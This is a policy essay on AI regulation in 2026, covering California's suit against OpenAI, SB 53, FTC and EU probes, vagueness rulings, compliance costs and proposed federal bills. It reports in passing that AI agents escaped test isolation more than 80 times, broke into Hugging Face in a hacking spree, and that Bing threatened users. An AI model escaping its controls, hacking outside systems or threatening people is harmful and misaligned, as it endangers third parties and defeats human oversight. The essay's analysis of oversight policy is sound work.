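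If Bonta wins, though, the result could affect OpenAI far more than a penalty under SB 53 would. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

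OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office during the investigation, but Bonta accuses the company of obstruction, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and would not give details of every incident it knew about.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office during the investigation that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times in testing. If none of those incidents injured anyone, SB 53's injury-based definitions would have required no reports. But by the rule of three, 80 harmless incidents would show only that fewer than about 4% of similar incidents cause an injury. A regulator should also want to know, before anyone gets hurt, whether such incidents are becoming more common.

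SB 53 did not cover the year's best-known AI incident because its thresholds for harm were exact and very high, which is almost the opposite of what critics of vague laws would predict. OpenAI could tell from the definitions that it probably didn't need to report the break-in. The unfair competition and nuisance laws do apply to the incident, but they give companies less warning, and OpenAI could not have learned from them how securely it had to isolate a test. Published promises help with both problems, because the company knows what it has promised and a court can check whether it kept its word.

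California had a reason to pass SB 53 even if regulators can use older laws against AI developers. Regulators need a published claim to bring a deception case, as the Pieces case showed, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish some. Much still depends on how those claims are worded, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows.

Other plaintiffs have chosen general laws too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over dangers to children and other alleged harms, with claims that included deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbots. The nonprofits that listed the agents' misbehaviour sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies only under California's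 unfair competition law. They could not have sued under SB 53 because only the attorney general can enforce its penalties.

### Federal and European investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also relying on a broad law that bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was examining possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced that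 either company broke the law.

A practice is legally "unfair" only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The Hugging Face incident might not fit this definition well, because the immediate victim was another company. A deception claim would be simpler if customers had relied on a false statement about safety.

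Two earlier computer security cases show how far such a broad law can be enforced. After hackers broke into the hotel chain Wyndham's computers three times, the FTC sued the company for poor security. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonable" security programme. The order didn't say clearly enough what LabMD had to do, so a court could not have enforced it.

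A regulator may therefore be able to prove wrongdoing under a broad duty but still have to specify what the company must do next. Bonta could face the same problem if he wins. An order telling OpenAI to test its models "safely" would be hard to enforce. A better order might require a named person to watch every high-risk test, outside engineers to try to break the isolation beforehand, and OpenAI to tell the state within 72 hours if a model gets out. These requirements would come only after something had gone wrong, but the judge could base them on evidence of what it was.

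So far, the AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only by sending information requests, on 24 August. Its powers to evaluate models and fine companies took effect 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The Act may also have a gap similar to California's, because it generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the incident involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a model it had not yet released. The AI Office would have a stronger legal basis for asking about a released model than an unreleased one, even if the unreleased one was more dangerous.

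### Vagueness challenges

American courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it prohibits or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The US Supreme Court said in Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982) that judges should tolerate more vagueness in laws regulating business, because companies can be expected to look up the law and plan ahead. The Court said judges should also tolerate more vagueness when penalties are civil rather than criminal, and less when a law interferes with free speech.

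xAI asked a federal judge to suspend California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics. In March 2026, he refused because xAI had not shown that its challenge was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

xAI had complained that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that its list of topics is not exhaustive, so a company can't know when it has disclosed enough. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, the judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with apparent ease. He also held that a list can give fair warning without being exhaustive. But he left some questions for later, such as whether the law covers systems that a company licenses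 from someone else.

The ruling is preliminary, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Both sides' written arguments were due between May and July, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). If the judge's reasoning survives, it would help California defend the list of topics in SB 53. OpenAI would have particular trouble arguing that its own framework is unconstitutionally vague, because it wrote the framework.

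The Ninth Circuit has been less tolerant of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. Also in March, it upheld an injunction against parts of the law, finding that terms such as "materially detrimental", "well-being" and "best interests of children" were probably too vague, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). California argued that its family courts already use the "best interests" standard, but the judges rejected the comparison. A family court applies the standard to one child after hearing evidence about that child's life, while a website would have to apply it to millions of children it knows little about.

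Colorado's original AI Act might have tested a broad duty more directly. xAI argued that the act didn't adequately define "reasonable care", "algorithmic discrimination" or "high-risk" AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The legislature replaced the act before any court decided whether xAI was right. "Reasonable care" would probably have been the easiest of these terms to defend, because courts have applied it to accidents for well over a century.

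California's Adam's Law could face a similar challenge. Its ban on flattery "disproportionate to the context" concerns what a chatbot says, so a court might apply the stricter test for speech. A company could also cite the Ninth Circuit's decision on the design code. The law's bans on claiming to be conscious or simulating romantic interest would be easier to defend, because what they prohibit is much clearer in advance.

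## What rules cost, whether they expand, and how drafters can limit both

A law can survive a vagueness challenge and still cost more than it is worth. Alexander and Krishnan disagree about how much safety rules slow companies down and whether the rules will keep expanding.

### What testing and delay cost

Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that testing AI models would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-6, which he expected to be $25 billion to $75 billion. He put the annual budgets of two nonprofits that do such testing, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and guessed that a large company would need about $25 million for similar work. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% instead. Alexander allowed perhaps another 1% for audits and chip tracking if lawmakers later required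 them.

That percentage applies only to the largest companies. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and $25 million of testing would be 5% of revenue for a company at that threshold. One percent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, half of such a company's revenue. A smaller company would train cheaper models and lose less from a delay, so its actual costs would be lower, but the testing might not get much cheaper.

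Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon that no organisation can fully separate compliance from its other work, and that coordinating with evaluators and lawyers slows everyone down. He compared this with Facebook's legal department, which he estimated at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He thinks the department strains the business by far more than 2.5%, but granted that Facebook presumably considers the slowdown worth the trouble it prevents. The comparison is loose, since many of those employees presumably work on contracts, patents and lawsuits. According to a later comment under the post, apparently Krishnan's own, he "triangulated" the figure, and it probably includes people who aren't attorneys.

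In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, Alexander replied that his tenfold increase already covered this friction and that Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but he thought of friction as a limit on speed rather than a tax.

The difference between added cost and added time matters if a company releases models often. Suppose it releases one every 26 weeks. If a law adds 1% to costs but causes no delay, the company still releases six models in three years. If each release also has to wait four weeks, about the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests for testing, it releases only five. But if the tests run while engineers are still finishing the product, the wait may be a few days or nothing.

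Companies already have the records that could show how long legal requirements delay a release. A regulator could ask for the dates when training ended, when each required test began and ended, and when the model was otherwise ready for release. The regulator would count only the days when the release was waiting for a legal requirement, and would leave out testing that the company would have done anyway. Another commenter on Krishnan's post pointed out that the leading companies already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily.

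Comparing releases from before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would be a start, but the results would be hard to interpret. Models became more dangerous over the same period, which gave companies their own reasons to test more. OpenAI's complaint about "great cost and delays" doesn't settle the question either, because it was about the company's own tighter controls.

### Counting products that never appeared

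The economist Alex Tabarrok popularised the phrase "invisible graveyard" in arguments about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman had already tried to estimate how many medicines a 1962 law had kept off the market. The law required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before it and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. He attributed essentially all of the drop to the law and concluded that its net effect on patients was like a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

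Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Drug makers may also have become more careful after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and FDA officials argued that important new medicines had declined much less than minor ones. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated that research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American rules, those rules roughly halved it, which is a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold drop.

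Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR, a broad EU technology law that took effect in 2018, led about a third of apps to leave Google's store and halved the number of new ones. They compared the store before and after the law took effect. Their estimate depends heavily on timing, because the store operates worldwide and offers no clean comparison group. Many of the lost apps may also have had few users or poor privacy.

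Both studies had long records of a product that researchers could count. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and covers so few companies that one cancelled model could change the result. A study of Colorado's original act would have been more practical, since thousands of businesses use hiring or lending software, but the state replaced the act before it took effect.

### Higgs's ratchet

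Krishnan also fears that a modest rule will create an apparatus that keeps expanding. The best-known account of such a ratchet is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. He argues that a government takes on new powers during a crisis and gives up only some of them afterwards, so it ends up with more power than it would otherwise have had. For example, American employers began withholding income tax from wages during the Second World War and have done so ever since.

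Krishnan's examples also mostly involve crises. He mentions financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the FDA, whose 1962 powers followed thalidomide. These examples support the claim that disasters make governments grow, but provide little evidence about whether vague wording makes them grow.

Until 2026, AI laws more often shrank than expanded. SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state legislatures had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. According to law professor Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. The amended act follows California's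 model and has much smaller penalties. Colorado replaced its duty of reasonable care, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. In each of these cases, vague or unfinished requirements helped opponents weaken or delay a law.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and within two days House members proposed a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators negotiated over a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, other lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence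 and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Proposing rules is easier than passing them, however. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

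Some of the growth came from advocates and legislators who had wanted it before the incident. Alexander predicted in 2025 that safety advocates would next ask for audits and chip tracking. Illinois enacted its audits two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and the Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a June 2026 House draft had already dropped California's requirement that a reportable incident cause actual harm.

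The growth does not appear to have come from officials stretching vague wording in SB 53 to cover new conduct. The state read the law narrowly after the break-in, and OpenAI asked the legislature to extend it. California's attorney general did apply broad wording to a new activity, but it was in general laws on business practices and nuisance. A new AI statute with narrower wording would not have removed those powers.

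Higgs's full cycle also requires the crisis to end. Until public concern fades, nobody can know how much of their new authority governments will give up.

### The three federal bills

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much each leaves to officials:

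| Bill | Duties or checks | Further powers for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | Approval needed before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or outside use | Binding safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities and required levels of human oversight |

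The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the state laws. Its July version set tiered duties based on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company can check most of these duties in advance, but it can't easily predict when officials will consider a model dangerous enough to block.

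The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

A limit on computing is easier to measure than a limit on capability. CAISI could tell a company to use no more than three times as much computing as it did the year before, and engineers could check that from the company's logs. Measuring a gain in capability depends on the test and how its results are compared. If a model's score rises from 20% to 60%, its correct answers triple but its errors only halve. A rise from 97% to 98% barely changes the score but cuts errors by a third.

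Limits on self-improvement have a similar problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. He is sceptical of new regulation but considers rules on securing training environments and reporting serious incidents more enforceable. A drafter could therefore introduce security duties now and delay any limit on self-improvement until a test is published.

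The proposals also gave companies less protection from state rules over time. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws, so companies could face both federal and state duties.

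### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Some safety advocates support modest laws because they hope legislators who pass one will be more willing to pass a stronger one. Psychologists call the similar effect in individuals "foot in the door", in which someone who agrees to a small request may become more likely to agree to a large one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence for it, and in some studies the small request made people less likely to agree to the large one. Studies of individuals are also a poor guide to legislatures, where opponents organise after the first law passes.

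Weak laws have sometimes expanded, but not always. Even when a strong law follows a weak one, growing public concern may have caused both. Illinois built on California's model, for example, but its legislators might have required audits without it.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) worries that a weak federal law, like the draft Anthropic circulated, could also use up the political will for a stronger one. Alexander expects small rules to limit later ones because preventing even a minor AI disaster would also prevent the panic and harsh legislation that might follow. Neither prediction has much evidence yet.

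The path from voluntary promises to law is easier to trace. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 and the EU's Code later included similar commitments, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around requiring such frameworks. Starting with voluntary promises lets legislators see what companies can do before they make it compulsory. A legal requirement then adds little cost for companies that already comply, and stops them from quietly abandoning a promise when a rival releases a better model.

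But companies that write the first version of the rules can also set a low standard. And a government can pressure companies to follow voluntary practices without passing a law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises the administration's current approach to approving models. A statute would at least give companies a text to challenge in court.

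### Asking for proof first

Krishnan wants the return on a regulation to be "directly visible", which is almost impossible for a rule against rare disasters. Suppose a law cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of going ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell make a related point about the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Statistically, those nine successes could rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

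A lawmaker can still estimate how much good a law would need to do to justify its cost. If five companies each trained two models a year and the law added $250 million to the cost of each model, it would cost $2.5 billion a year. To break even, it would have to cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 2.5 percentage points, or of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.25 points. People can then debate whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

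Casper and his co-authors mainly argue that demanding proof first can prevent anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to publish it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers also warn companies against recording dangers in emails and memos, because those documents can help an opponent in court. Without a duty to document risks, a company may be legally safer knowing less about them.

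They therefore separate limits on what developers may do with AI from duties about how developers build it, much as a ban on a food ingredient differs from a nutrition label. They accept that uncertainty may be a reason to delay limits, but they consider it a reason to impose duties, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and note that large developers had already committed to some of the most burdensome.

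They concede that these duties could lead to stricter rules or more liability. They answer that lawmakers would still have to decide what to do with the evidence, and that a democratic society shouldn't protect itself from information. This argument is persuasive for disclosure, but less so for the whole system of duties. A regulator that receives 15 new kinds of report needs staff to read them, and the kill-switch bill shows how quickly legislators can react to one frightening event. The argument would be stronger if a law also specified what evidence would lead to fewer duties.

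Salib thinks many AI regulations are badly written and misguided, but notes that critics of targeted safety laws often raise objections that would apply to any law: some of its terms are vague, its regulator has limited resources, and its fixed costs are harder on small companies. He argues that people should reject an imperfect bill in favour of federal action only if they can describe a better federal bill and have reason to expect Congress to offer it.

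Salib made that case in June 2025, when no American state had a law aimed at AI catastrophes. He predicted that states might copy one another rather than pass conflicting rules, and New York and Illinois later largely followed California. He also expected no federal safety law soon, and Congress hadn't passed one by early December 2026. But the delay in New York led to clearer duties and smaller penalties, so critics of the original bill got some of what they wanted.

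His argument depends on the bill being good by its critics' standards. RAISE covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training, let them choose their own safeguards and barred private lawsuits. A broad bill covering thousands of small businesses would need a separate defence.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a poor law is worse than none. In its mathematical model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system and a second turns it into a product. Each can pay to make the technology safer, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company.

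In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, *s*. The developer brings the system to safety level *d*, which costs it *d*<sup>2</sup>, and the product company raises it from *d* to *s*, which costs (*s* − *d*)<sup>2</sup>. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: *s*/2 − *d*<sup>2</sup>

Product company: *s*/2 − (*s* − *d*)<sup>2</sup>

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. If the law requires the product company to reach 0.49, the developer can spend nothing on safety, because it knows the product company must make up the difference and can still earn a tiny profit. The law therefore reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

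| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.49 for the product company | Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the product company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the developer finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Product company's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The loss can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the product company lowers safety to that minimum, a drop of up to a quarter. Minimums for both companies can double safety and raise both companies' profits, because each knows that the other must do its share.

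These results depend on the strong assumptions that customers pay more for safer products, the regulator can measure safety exactly, nobody breaks the law, and the developer knows the product company's costs. Regulators lack an exact measure for most frontier AI risks, and customers may not notice or pay for protection against a catastrophe. Laufer and colleagues find the same effect when companies can also spend on performance, but they test it in simulations rather than real markets.

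"Weak" here means a low minimum that applies only to the product company. SB 53 regulates developers, so the model doesn't show that it will backfire. The model gives more reason to worry about leaving all AI regulation to rules on particular uses, such as hiring or medicine. A drafter of those rules could require the developer to share its test results and correct faults that only it can fix.

### Tools for limiting cost and growth

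**Expiry dates** force lawmakers to decide whether a rule should continue, with mixed results. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It let the 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004. Politics may matter more than evidence in deciding which laws survive. In the June AI draft, the override of state laws would have expired after three years, which would have allowed more regulation.

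Drafters of AI rules have the best reason to put expiry dates on named tests and numerical thresholds, because these become outdated quickly. Ending incident reporting on the same date would be a mistake, because lawmakers need the reports to decide what to renew.

**Scheduled reviews** are less drastic but easier to ignore. California's review of SB 53's definitions, for example, only produces recommendations. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that mandatory reviews of federal regulations most often led to no change, and that voluntary ones led to action more often. Agencies may choose to review the rules they already want to change, so this doesn't prove that mandatory reviews are useless. A drafter could give the review to someone other than the regulator and require the regulator to answer each recommendation within, say, 90 days.

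**Adjustable thresholds** prevent the expansion that occurs when a rule's number stays fixed while prices change. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 for half a century with no adjustment for inflation, so the rule gradually covered much smaller sums in real terms. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations will similarly cover less expensive training runs as computing gets cheaper. The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, which is faster but gives officials more power.

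Drafters could also set the threshold by formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run that any company reported in the previous year. This would keep the law focused on the leading companies without a new vote. But as the threshold rose, the law would stop covering some models that were still just as dangerous, so a formula suits duties such as publishing a framework better than it suits weapons safeguards.

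**Safe harbours** protect a company from some penalties if it follows a named standard or passes an approved check. They reduce the cost of vague duties because the company knows one way to comply. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports independent verification, argues in Capitol Releases that accountable, competing verifiers will work, but that trying to write perfect, permanent rules won't. However, a company may choose the most lenient verifier. Lorica points to credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them.

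Experience with children's privacy shows that the government also has to supervise the verifiers. The FTC approves private programmes whose members receive favourable treatment under the federal children's privacy law. In 2021, it removed one run by a company called Aristotle after raising concerns about its monitoring. For AI, a drafter could limit the protection to the risks that the verifier tested and withdraw it from any company that hid a result. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that liability without a blanket safe harbour would attach consequences to the other duties in a proposed federal framework. However, the framework states that liability only as a single principle.

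**A stated measure of success** would come closest to the visible return that Krishnan wants. A law mandating outside red-teaming could require the regulator to publish each year how many days releases waited for the testers and how many serious faults the testers found that the company had missed. The law could also end the mandate if the testers find no such faults in 30 releases.

There is little evidence on whether legislatures act on measures like these. The drafter also has to choose carefully how many releases without a missed fault would justify ending the tests. By the rule of three, 30 such releases would still be consistent with a missed fault in almost 10% of releases. That rate might be too high to end the tests when the risk is mass casualties, but it could be low enough when the faults are minor.
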